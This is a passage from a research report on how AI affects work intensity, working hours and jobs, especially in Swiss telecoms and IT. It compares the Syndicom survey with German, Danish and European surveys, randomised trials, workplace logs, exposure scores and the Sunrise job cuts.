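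Expectations may rise as more people use AI. EY's *Artificial intelligence widely established in Swiss companies* (2026) reports that 89% of respondents use AI in their daily work, close to the 86% of Syndicom respondents who use it at least once a week. Almost a quarter of EY's respondents work in banking, so its figure, like Syndicom's, does not represent the whole workforce.

A representative German survey found much less intensive use of AI than the Syndicom survey did. *Low barriers, high stakes*, by Arntz, Baum and colleagues, reports that 64% of employees used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently. The German data are from 2024 and cover all occupations, not just those in telecoms and IT, which explains some of the gap. Self-selection in the Syndicom survey probably explains some of the rest.

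The same German survey provides the best evidence on work intensity from outside Switzerland. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 9,800 employees for *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)*, a report published by Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. They compared people who had increased their use of AI over the previous five years with others, controlling for several characteristics. Those who had increased their use reported more complex tasks and more freedom in how they worked, but also higher work intensity.

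This finding is similar to one in the Syndicom study, but it comes from a sample that no union recruited. In the Syndicom survey, frequent AI users were also more likely than people who rarely or never use AI to report higher work intensity. Recruitment through Syndicom may have raised the percentages, but it is unlikely to have created the whole pattern.

The German researchers found no statistically significant link between AI use and employees' health. That fits another Swiss finding, that frequent users felt overwhelmed by technological change about as often as non-users did. Working faster doesn't necessarily make people ill, at least not within the period studied. But harm can take years to appear, and people who cope badly with a faster pace may have changed jobs before the surveys took place.

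The survey took place at a single point in time, so, like the Swiss one, it can't establish the direction of cause. Greater freedom at work may explain part of the result, since employees who can choose how they work are better able to try new tools and take on more work.

#### A more favourable view from works councils

German works councils, which represent employees within a company, gave a more reassuring answer. In *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?*, Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong (2026) used surveys from 2023 and 2025 that each covered about 3,700 workplaces with a works council or its public-sector equivalent. They examined how AI had affected the amount and pressure of work in the workplaces that had introduced it.

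Just over half of the councils had noticed no real change, according to Böckler Impuls (2026), the magazine of the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation. In private companies, about a third said AI had reduced the burden and roughly one in six said it had increased it. In the public sector, the two groups were about the same size. Other digital technologies had created additional work more often than AI had.

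This result is hard to dismiss for two reasons. The foundation is close to the unions, so its institute, which ran the survey, has little reason to play down pressure at work. The survey also let the councils report a decrease, an increase or no change, a choice that Syndicom's statement on work intensity did not give its respondents. Syndicom's questions on time and demands did offer that choice, and "about the same" was the most common answer there too.

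But the councils were answering for whole workplaces, and a council member may know about complaints and overtime without knowing that a programmer now runs three agents. Arntz and colleagues found that most German employees who use AI do so informally, and a council asked about AI that the company has introduced could easily overlook informal use. The answers also come from far fewer than 3,700 workplaces, because only about a tenth of the private companies in the survey had introduced AI in the period studied.

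Böckler Impuls uses workload, work intensity and "more work" interchangeably, but a council could reasonably say that there was less to do even though the remaining work had become faster. The researchers suspect that AI has different effects where councils help to introduce it. Staff in these workplaces had also received extensive training, and many other employers offer neither that training nor a role for councils.

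The study described in heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* supports that suspicion. Researchers interviewed managers and works council chairs in more than 230 cases in Germany. Reports of stressful work intensification were less common where management had actively involved the council from the start. Heise attributes these reports to employees, although the researchers interviewed managers and council chairs. Companies that consult early may also treat their staff better in other ways, so the consultation itself may not explain the difference.

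Some employers say they want to use AI to make work less intense. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, compares surveys of German managers and works councils from 2024 and 2025. Companies mainly wanted to use the gains from AI to improve products, avoid errors, and cut overtime and work intensity. These aims are weaker evidence than results would be, but they show that not every company plans to fill all the time it saves with new work.

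#### A survey that includes Switzerland but not AI alone

*OSH Pulse 2025* (2025), a survey by the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), has the largest sample. In spring 2025, interviewers questioned a representative sample of more than 28,000 workers by phone in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. Switzerland took part for the first time.

In the published overview, 48% said that digital technologies determine the speed or pace of their work, and 28% said that these technologies increase their workload. The 48% is close to the 46% in the Syndicom survey only by coincidence. Digital technologies include scheduling software, scanners and email as well as AI, and a machine can set the pace of someone's work without making it faster than last year.

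The gap between the two European figures is more useful, because it confirms that workers distinguish between pace and workload when asked about both. A future Syndicom survey could ask about both too. According to EU-OSHA's *Climate risks*, which summarises the same European survey, 44% of workers report severe workload pressure, whatever the cause. Many employees who are asked about strain "since AI became more important" were therefore probably under pressure before then.

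### Do representative samples give lower figures?

The table sets the main studies beside the Syndicom survey.

| Study | Who took part | How they came to take part | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoplan | 492 employees in the Swiss ICT sectors, 2026 | Volunteers invited through union channels | Agreement that work intensity has increased | 46% agree |
| Majkovic and colleagues | 30 professionals and managers, nearly all in Switzerland, 2025 | Only daily users of generative AI could join | Whether AI mainly brings relief or pressure | Most feel relieved, some expect rising demands on output |
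| Ranganathan and Ye | Staff of a US technology company with about 200 employees, 2025 | Researchers studied one workplace | Observed working habits, plus interviews | Faster pace, more tasks, longer spread of hours |
| Arntz and colleagues | About 9,800 employees in Germany, 2024 | Representative sample | Link between increased AI use and work intensity | More AI use goes with higher intensity |
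| *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* | Works councils in about 3,700 German workplaces, 2023 and 2025 | Workplaces with employee representation | Effect of introducing AI on the burden of work | Over half see no change; in private firms, more see a decrease than an increase |
| EU-OSHA | More than 28,000 workers in Europe, 2025 | Representative sample, by phone | Effects of all digital technologies | 48% say they set the pace, 28% that they raise workload |

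AI use is far lower in the representative German sample than in the Syndicom survey. None of these studies gives a percentage for work intensity that can fairly be compared with the 46%. The German employee survey shows a link between AI use and intensity, and the European one doesn't separate AI from other technology. The works councils' answers suggest a lower figure, but they don't come from individual employees.

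How much a workforce uses AI could make a large difference to these results. If a workforce had the German shares of 20% frequent users, 44% occasional users and 36% non-users, and each group answered as it did in the Syndicom survey, about 31% would say their work had become more intense, instead of 46%. About 18% would say they had become more productive, instead of 52%.

These figures aren't estimates for Germany or Switzerland, because the two surveys may define frequent use differently. Much of the 31% would also come from people who don't use AI, so it's doubtful that AI caused all of it. But a representative survey of all employees would probably produce lower figures for both strain and benefit.

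The drop would probably be smaller in telecoms and IT alone, because AI use there is likely to be well above the national average. AI use has also spread since 2024. A representative survey of these industries in 2026 could therefore produce a figure fairly close to 46%.

Thirty interviews can't supply that percentage, but they can show the order in which things happen, which the Syndicom survey couldn't. A ZHAW participant finishes early, starts something new and later finds that the company has included the extra work in its plans. A Syndicom respondent who agreed that work intensity had increased might have gone through the same thing, or might have lost a colleague whom the company didn't replace.

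Observing workers can reveal what they fail to mention. An employee who restarts an old project because AI can work on it in the background may not think of this as extra work, though it is, and might truthfully say in a survey that AI saves time. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to combine the methods and follow the same people for longer. VBG (2026), a German statutory accident insurer, lists such long-term studies among the main gaps in research on AI and strain at work, along with tested questionnaires and comparisons between industries.

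## What experiments and workplace records show about time and workload

A randomised trial can establish whether AI caused a change, which surveys and interviews can't. If a company gives an assistant to a random half of its staff, the two halves differ beforehand only by chance, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the assistant. Logs and payroll records show what people did, such as when they sent an email or how many hours their employer paid for, without relying on anyone's memory.

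Neither experiments nor workplace records are much use for measuring strain. A log shows how long a chat lasted but not how the worker felt afterwards, and most of these studies measure work intensity only indirectly, by how much people get done in a given time. The tools also differ, as some trials tested assistants from 2023 and 2024 that only suggested or summarised text, while developers in the latest studies hand whole tasks to AI agents.

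### What can happen to 15 saved minutes

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an employee does six similar one-hour tasks a day and spends the rest of her day on meetings and other work. AI then cuts each task to 45 minutes.

| What happens next | Tasks a day | Time per task | Total time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 | 60 min | 6 h |
| She keeps the saved time | 6 | 45 min | 4 h 30 min |
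| Her employer adds a third more tasks | 8 | 45 min | 6 h |
| Checking takes 10 of the 15 minutes | 6 | 55 min | 5 h 30 min |
| A third more tasks, and checking as well | 8 | 55 min | 7 h 20 min |

If she keeps the saved time, she gains an hour and a half a day and can go home earlier or work more calmly. If she gets a third more tasks, she works the same hours as before AI but has to finish a task every 45 minutes instead of every hour. If she has to check the results but gets no extra tasks, she gains only half an hour.

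The situation in the last row can arise when a manager hears that the task now takes 45 minutes and plans accordingly, without allowing time for checking. The employee then needs an hour and 20 minutes more than before AI. She can stay late, drop other work or check less carefully.

In all four cases, she could truthfully report in a survey that each task takes less time. Her payroll record would also be the same in each case if her contract didn't change and her overtime was unpaid. A study has to measure both output and hours to tell the cases apart, and few do.

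### Customer support

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond carried out the best-known study of AI in customer support. Agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, according to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a Microsoft report that cites the 2023 version of their paper. At that rate, an agent deals with eight customers in the time that seven used to take, which is a faster pace whether or not the agent minds it. The study tested an early GPT-based assistant, so the size of the gain may be out of date.

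A later randomised trial found much smaller savings. In January and February 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave about half of 5,940 fairly new chat agents an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to it shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Identifying the problem took 7.9% less time, a saving of about three seconds.

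One reason is that agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. The researchers estimated that using them in every chat would have made chats about 4% shorter. Customers were slightly more satisfied, but just as many came back with the same problem within three days.

The agents handled between two and three chats at once on average, so these few seconds weren't all free time. When one chat ended sooner, another customer was usually waiting for a reply. The best-rated agents had particular trouble fitting the assistant into this routine. When they used it, they spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, and more customers contacted the company again within ten minutes.

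In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI agent handle some simple chats by itself. In a 17-day trial with 647 workers, a randomly chosen test group supervised these chats, took over when something went wrong, and handled all other chats as before. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that chats became shorter and that workers switched away less often from the ones they handled themselves.

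AI reduced multitasking in this trial, whereas half of the contact-centre respondents in the Syndicom survey said they multitask more often. Perhaps the outcome depends on whether AI takes over conversations or gives workers another window to watch. The trial may also have been too weak a test, because fewer than 10% of chats were simple enough for the AI agent.

Customers rated the chats that AI could handle much lower than before. Human workers rescued the conversation when the AI agent had reached a technical limit, but did less well when software called them in because a customer was already annoyed. In those cases they wrote fewer messages and took less initiative. Taking over a chat with an angry customer halfway through is presumably unpleasant, but Wang and colleagues used personnel records, logs and transcripts, which contain nothing about how the workers felt.

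Pay is another reason for caution in applying this to Switzerland. The workers in the second trial were freelancers whose pay rose with the number of chats they completed, so shorter chats let them earn more in the same time. An employee on a monthly salary who takes more calls may earn nothing extra.

### Email, meetings and documents

The largest trial of an AI office assistant is closer to the daily work of many Syndicom respondents. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave a random half of 7,137 employees access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarises and drafts emails, documents and meeting notes. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups over six months using logs from Microsoft's programs.

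| Hours per week | Before the trial | Effect of having access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside normal working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Longer periods without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |

"Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. People spent less time on email but replied to about as many email conversations as before. They also did less email in the evening and had more uninterrupted time during the day.

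Microsoft sells Copilot, and three of the four researchers worked there. The random assignment makes it harder to get a flattering result by choosing a convenient comparison. In a revised version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues report no detectable change in the quantity or mix of people's tasks. The logs cover only some programs, and it is unclear where the saved hours went. Some may have gone to work outside these programs and some to longer breaks.

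Telecoms employees used Copilot in 48% of weeks, more than employees in any other industry. But only about 12% of the typical participant's close colleagues had it, so the trial took place well before the stage at which one of the ZHAW interviewees expected pressure to set in. Dillon and colleagues found no clear difference between people with more and fewer colleagues on Copilot, but even in the better-equipped teams, only 37% had it on average.

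#### A monitoring company finds the opposite

ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring staff, published figures in March 2026 that seem to contradict the trial. It compared 10,584 people's computer activity in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Fortune (2026) reports that time on email rose by 104% and time on chat and messaging by 145%. Time on every kind of activity rose by at least 27%.

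These figures can't describe the length of people's working days. If every activity took at least 27% longer, an eight-hour day would have grown to more than ten hours. But Williams (2026) reports in *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads* that the average day in ActivTrak's full data, covering 163,638 employees, became slightly shorter. Some of the 10,584 may have been new in their jobs during the first 180 days, or the software may have recorded more of their activity later.

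The comparison also has no group without AI. The Copilot trial is therefore much better evidence on whether AI causes people to spend more time on email, even though its tools are older.

ActivTrak's wider results are less dramatic. HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak Study Finds AI Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* reports a 2% shorter workday, 12% more multitasking and 34% more collaboration. A shorter but denser day would fit what many Syndicom respondents reported, but it would also fit other changes in office work over the same period.

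### Software: twice the output, and twice as much to review

The most detailed records of pace and hours come from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. Output was measured by the number of completed pull requests, which are code changes that a developer submits for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the activity of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

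| Average per developer | January to April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month | 21 | 43 |
| Days with activity a month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Weekend days with activity a month | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |

The company reached its goal, mostly because developers submitted more on each working day. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase linked to AI use. A developer who submitted 2.5 packages a day had more changes to describe, follow and answer for, but she wasn't necessarily rushing, because AI was writing much of the code by then.

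Work also spread a little further into evenings and weekends. The figures probably overstate this change, because each pull request leaves a time stamp, so people who submit more are recorded working late more often. The researchers found the same pattern when they excluded code entries that AI agents can create on their own.

The study wasn't a randomised trial, since developers chose when to start using AI. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same months. They estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times the old level, and that it could explain at most the full doubling if it also caused the rise that all developers shared. This is high compared with earlier studies, in which the number of completed pull requests rose by between a few percent and over 60%, as *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line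 AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes. The company paid for unlimited use of AI and had a lot of new code, which suits the tools, so other employers can expect smaller gains.

Managers had the largest gain after they started using AI, about 86%, probably because some who had written little code began to write more. People in the Berkeley study also took on work that used to be someone else's, one of the researchers told Counts.

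#### Who checks the extra code

The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without a comment.

Automated reviewers took on much of the rest. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. This resembles the last row of the worked example, in which output rises and the employee has too little time to check it. He and colleagues found no sudden rise in withdrawn changes or follow-up repairs, but these measures would miss problems that take longer to appear.

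Two surveys from November 2026 suggest how this work feels to people using much newer tools than those in the Copilot trial. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), 55% of respondents said they had to deal with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Estimates of the time people save with their own tools don't include those hours. Of the technical staff who use agents, 51% said the agents reduced their mental load and 31% said they increased it.

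The other survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), helps interpret the Syndicom study because it links two answers from the same people, which Ecoplan's published figures do not. Of 203 developers, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents both agreed with this and rated at least five supervision activities, such as checking changes, as very or extremely demanding. This makes it more plausible that many of the Swiss programmers also experience both benefit and strain.

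### How well people judge the time they save

The best evidence on this comes from METR, a US research organisation that tests AI systems. Its trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

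Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

With so few developers, the slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, finds a similar average but a range from no real change to 42% more time. Even the favourable end of that range is far from a saving of 20%, so the gap between belief and measurement remains. In the reanalysis, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their code after a review with AI and 9.7 without. The difference could be a sign of hidden checking work, but it could also be due to chance.

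The 19% slowdown is not a reliable description of today's tools. When METR repeated the trial with tools from late 2025, it estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial and 4% less for 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no saving.

METR considers even these results unreliable and thinks the real saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

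The other difficulty is multitasking. Some developers started an agent on one task, worked on something else while they waited, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. If an agent works for 40 minutes and the developer spends ten of them giving instructions and checking, the developer could report either ten minutes or 40. An employee answering Ecoplan's question about time spent could have the same problem.

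People's own estimates of how much AI helps them have become very high. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and said the value of their work had risen by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how inaccurate the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

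Comparing survey answers with logs gives a more favourable view of people's judgement. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of the developers surveyed said AI tools had increased their productivity. The logs show that the number of characters typed rose much more steeply among AI users than among non-users, so the two sources agree on the direction of change. But 57% of those surveyed also said they spent less time coding, and a count of characters cannot confirm or refute that.

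People seem to be better at noticing that AI helps than at judging how much. Participants in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI saved them time, but those in the customer-support and office studies were right on average, with measured savings ranging from a few seconds per chat to a few hours of email a week. Ecoplan's ratings of whether an activity takes less time are therefore probably more reliable than the claim by 69% of respondents that AI saves them *considerable* time.

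### Do the savings shorten the working day?

Denmark has the best data on this question. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can help a lot, including software development, IT support and customer support. The researchers compared how hours and pay had changed for chatbot users and similar non-users since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

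The researchers found no effect on recorded hours or earnings, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day and of those who reported large benefits. Most of these workers negotiate with their employer every year, so a lack of opportunity to change hours or pay doesn't explain the result.

An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), reports an average time saving of 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Most of the saved time went into more work. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they used saved time for other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. These are self-reports, but they are consistent with the unchanged hours and with what participants in the ZHAW interviews said about their own saved time.

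Chatbots also created work. Even where employers did not promote them, 12% of users reported extra work as a result, either more of the same tasks or new ones. So did 4% of people who had never used a chatbot. Around a third of the new AI-related tasks consisted of checking the quality of AI results or dealing with ethics and compliance.

The Danish result has gaps that matter for the Syndicom study. The hours come from a tax authority register, which probably doesn't include unpaid evening email. Because the researchers compared users with non-users, they would also miss any change that affected both groups equally, such as higher targets for a whole department. They looked for such effects in several ways and found no sign of them in pay or employment, but the pace of work can rise without a change in pay. The data also end in December 2024, before AI agents became common.

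The two studies with detailed logs found opposite results for work outside normal hours. Employees with Copilot did less email in the evening, while developers at the company with the doubling goal did more work at unusual times. Pressure from that goal may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it, because activity outside usual hours rose after individual developers started using AI, even compared with colleagues who faced the same goal in the same months. Newer tools may also lead people to check on an agent in the evening, which they had no reason to do with Copilot in 2024.

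Time diaries, in which people write down everything they do in a day, also cover unpaid work. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used American diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found longer working hours and less leisure in occupations with higher AI exposure. The diaries don't record whether a person used AI, and they include only one year after ChatGPT's launch, so they are weaker evidence about today's tools than the Danish records are about the tools of 2024.

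Jiang and colleagues found that the link between AI and longer hours was stronger where AI makes it easier to monitor employees and where workers have little bargaining power. This might help explain why the American and Danish results differ, though unpaid hours, which only the diaries capture, could explain the difference just as well.

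## What is known about job losses

The Syndicom study doesn't forecast how many jobs AI will create or destroy, and a survey of people still in work can't show how many others have lost their jobs. Ecoplan therefore relied on other research for this question. Exposure models estimate what AI could technically do, and labour-market statistics show what has changed but not always why. Forecasts and company surveys mostly show what employers expect.

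### What an exposure score means

The KOF Swiss Economic Institute at ETH Zurich has produced the most detailed Swiss figures. Kläui and Siegenthaler (2025), in *KI und der Schweizer Arbeitsmarkt*, used a score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues developed. The method breaks an occupation into tasks and asks whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time for each by at least half. In simplified form, the score is

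β = (a + 0.5 × b) / n

where a is the number of tasks the model could speed up this much by itself, b is the number for which it would also need extra software, and n is the number of all tasks. Take an invented support job with ten tasks. A language model could halve the time for four of them by itself, and for another four if someone connected it to the customer database. The job scores (4 + 2) / 10, or 0.6.

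Application programmers have an exposure score of 0.94 and database developers and administrators 0.91, while cleaners and caretakers score about zero. Many of the most exposed occupations require high qualifications and pay above-average wages. Earlier computers and robots mainly affected routine work, which tends to have low or mid-range pay.

A score of 0.94 doesn't mean that 94% of a programmer's work will disappear, because the score doesn't depend on how much software a company wants. If ten programmers can write the same software in half the time, a company that wants the same amount needs only five of them, while a company that wants twice as much still needs all ten.

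Some models therefore add a second score for complementarity, which estimates how well AI can support people in an occupation without replacing them. According to Ecoplan, the International Monetary Fund considered personal contact, responsibility, the consequences of mistakes and the freedom to make decisions. For example, a doctor may use AI to read up on a rare disease, but patients still want a doctor to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

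In the Swiss analysis by Avenir Suisse, doctors and pharmacists have average exposure to AI but one of the highest complementarity scores. Business economists and communications specialists, like contact-centre and secretarial staff, are more likely to be in the at-risk group because a company could hand more of their tasks over to AI.

These complementarity scores are still predictions. They are based on the assumption that companies will keep people where mistakes have serious consequences or customers value personal contact, but a company under pressure to save money may not.

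### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Kläui and Siegenthaler also examined whether occupations exposed to AI had fared worse since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They used the official register of unemployed people and a database of almost all online job advertisements in Switzerland, both up to August 2025. They divided occupations into three groups by exposure, each with about a third of the unemployed in autumn 2022, and compared how unemployment and job advertisements changed in each group before and after ChatGPT appeared.

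The number of unemployed people aged 20 to 49 rose about 27% more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. The difference was somewhat smaller for people aged 50 and over.

The 27% is the increase in the number of unemployed people in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed one, not an unemployment rate. For example, if the number rises from 1,000 to 1,200 in the least exposed group and from 1,000 to 1,524 in the most exposed one, the relative increase is 1,524 / 1,200 − 1, or 27%. In the real data, the most exposed group had about 7,400 more unemployed people than the least exposed one in the last year of the study.

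The timing makes it plausible that AI had an influence. The groups had followed similar trends for twelve years and began to diverge in autumn 2022. The researchers also got a similar result with a different measure, based on what people had asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do.

Job advertisements for exposed occupations fell by 38% relative to those for the least exposed, which suggests that employers wanted fewer workers and not just that more people were looking for work. Kläui and Siegenthaler are more cautious about the size of this effect, because advertisements for exposed occupations had also done worse in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Their comparison removes the effects of anything that affects all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown, but not those of a slump that mainly affects IT. If companies cut their technology budgets after the pandemic, that could have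 produced similar figures.

Unemployment rose almost twice as much among programmers, software developers and systems analysts as in the least exposed occupations. The differences were smaller, and in some cases negative, for general office staff and sales agents.

This is unexpected given the complementarity scores, since Avenir Suisse considers office work easier to replace than many highly qualified jobs. Companies may have found it easier to use AI for programming, or the problems in IT may have had other causes. Call-centre information staff are among the 30 most exposed occupations in the KOF study, but Kläui and Siegenthaler don't single them out for an especially sharp rise.

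None of this shows how many jobs Switzerland has lost to AI. If exposed occupations lost 5,000 jobs and other occupations gained 5,000, the comparison would show a clear difference even though total employment hadn't changed. Total employment grew by 7.4% between the third quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025. Kläui and Siegenthaler think AI may have contributed to this growth by making companies more productive.

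#### A less clear picture elsewhere

Anthropic's 2026 analysis of the United States, which Ecoplan summarises, reached a different result. It found no systematic rise in unemployment in occupations where people use AI a lot, but it found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in the more exposed ones. The KOF study mainly measured what AI could do, while Anthropic measured what people use it for, so the studies differ in which occupations they count as exposed, as well as in country. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how people see the effects on jobs.

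According to Ecoplan, the consulting firm PwC found that job advertisements and advertised wages were still rising internationally in many occupations exposed to AI. But in the Swiss part of PwC's *2025 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2025), advertisements grew less in more exposed occupations (442% on average) than in less exposed ones (617%). The correlation between exposure and growth was −0.31, so differences in exposure account for only about a tenth of the variation in growth between occupations (0.31² ≈ 0.10). The number of jobs can't have grown by several hundred per cent, so the increases probably reflect changes in how employers advertise.

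Newer Swiss figures don't suggest a quick recovery in work exposed to AI. *Artificial intelligence begins to weigh on the labor market* (2026), published on kmu.admin.ch, the government's website for small businesses, reports that vacancies rose slightly in the last quarter of 2025 but were still 4% below the previous year. Advertisements for sales, administrative and commercial occupations fell by 20% in 2025, the sharpest drop, and IT was also among the worst-affected areas. The decline in office work may therefore be catching up with the decline in programming. But a 20% drop in advertisements doesn't mean a 20% drop in jobs, because advertisements can also fall when fewer people change jobs and leave a post to fill.

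### A forecast that leaves AI out

By contrast, the consulting firm BSS forecast in 2025 that Switzerland would need many more ICT specialists and considerable additional training in ICT occupations up to 2033. BSS deliberately left out an AI scenario because it considered AI's effect on the number of ICT jobs impossible to estimate reliably. According to Ecoplan, BSS thought the skills needed within these occupations would probably change.

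The forecast is therefore not evidence that ICT jobs are safe from AI. It will be too high if AI lets a company do the same work with a tenth fewer programmers, and it could be too low if cheaper software leads customers to order much more of it.

Demand for ICT workers can also be high while unemployment among them rises. A bank may be unable to find a security specialist while a web developer who lost his job nearby can't find another. Retraining takes time, and some people never manage to switch. For someone planning a career, the total number of ICT jobs in 2033 matters less than whether employers will want that person's skills.

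BSS also counts people by occupation, not by employer, so Sunrise could cut marketing and finance jobs without affecting the demand BSS describes.

### How beginners are supposed to learn

The simple tasks that AI could take over from beginners include research, documentation, first drafts and basic programming. Beginners are slow at these tasks and someone has to correct them, but the work teaches them what they need for harder tasks.

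Suppose a senior developer spends five hours a week supervising a beginner who writes simple code. If AI writes the same code and she needs only one hour to check it, the company saves four hours of her time a week and the beginner's salary. The company benefits this year, but when she leaves, perhaps eight years later, nobody in the team has learned to do her job. Each company also has a reason to leave training to others, because it can try to hire their experienced staff. These numbers are invented, and nobody has followed companies long enough to see whether this happens.

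There is better evidence that employers are advertising fewer jobs for beginners. The Next Web's *Swiss study finds fewer job ads for career starters* reports on an analysis of 7.3 million advertisements by the recruitment portal Jobs.ch. In 2025, the number aimed at career starters was just under a third lower than the average before generative AI. The decline was steepest in office and knowledge work that AI can readily support or partly automate.

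AI could explain this pattern, but a weak economy also tends to affect beginners first. Companies find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, and a company that expects a bad year can do without a trainee more easily than without its only database specialist.

Employers are also asking more of the beginners they do hire. In its Swiss report, PwC (2026) finds that junior roles with high AI exposure are seven times as likely as those with the least exposure to require skills traditionally expected of senior staff, such as leadership and strategic thinking. AI probably doesn't account for the whole difference, since a junior consultant would need more strategic thinking than a junior warehouse worker even without it.

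The KOF result for "younger" people is limited evidence about beginners, because the group extends to the age of 49. Kläui and Siegenthaler suggest that younger people did worse because they are more likely to be looking for a job, while older people often have a stable position and only notice the lack of vacancies if they lose it. The unemployment register also misses graduates who can't find work but don't register, for instance because they stay at university for another degree.

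Weaker hiring could also explain why studies of employed people find so little effect from AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Danish records up to the end of 2024, but they compared people who had jobs, which left out anyone who was never hired.

### The same volume with fewer staff

A company representative interviewed for the study hoped to handle the same volume of business with fewer staff. Ecoplan mentions this aim while discussing contact centres but doesn't identify the representative, and it warns against drawing conclusions about the whole industry.

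A hypothetical call centre that answers 2,000 calls a day needs 50 agents if each handles 40 calls. If automatic summaries let each agent handle 50 calls, it needs only 40 agents. The summaries save time on every call, but the remaining agents work at a faster pace and ten jobs are gone. The company could cut these jobs without dismissing anyone if ten agents left voluntarily and it didn't replace them.

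Companies seem to leave vacancies unfilled because of AI at least as often as they cut existing jobs. Swissinfo's *AI has mixed impact on the workforce of Swiss companies* reports an EY survey in which about 7% of companies had cut jobs because of AI, while 11% had left vacancies unfilled. But 18% of respondents said AI had created additional jobs in their company, for example in data science. These are percentages of companies, not jobs, so a company that hired one AI engineer counts as much as one that cut 300 posts.

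Another 42% of companies couldn't clearly judge AI's effect on their workforce, so outsiders should be careful about attributing particular job cuts to AI.

### Sunrise cuts more than 500 posts

Sunrise, Switzerland's second-largest telecoms company, is the clearest example of this difficulty. On 21 September 2026, it announced that it might cut up to 450 of its 2,900 full-time posts. One of its representatives had spoken at the presentation of the Syndicom study 17 days earlier.

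Swissinfo reports that Sunrise cut 166 posts in spring 2024, slightly fewer than the 180 it had planned. In early 2026 it proposed further cuts, and Syndicom demanded that it avoid redundancies altogether. After the consultation, Sunrise called 147 redundancies "unavoidable", according to Advanced Television's *Sunrise confirms 147 redundancies* (2026).

The reasons the company gave changed over the year.

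| Date in 2026 | Step | What Sunrise gave as reasons or means |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 147 redundancies | Fewer levels of management, clearer responsibilities, merging overlapping functions |
| 21 September | Up to 450 posts under review | Preparing for changes in markets and technology, substantial savings |
| By 12 October | Same plan | AI and data-based automation among the "tools" |
| 23 October | 358 redundancies | Competitiveness, efficiency, faster growth and innovation |
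| 10 November | Most of the 358 cuts complete | Clearer priorities and responsibilities, use of technology |

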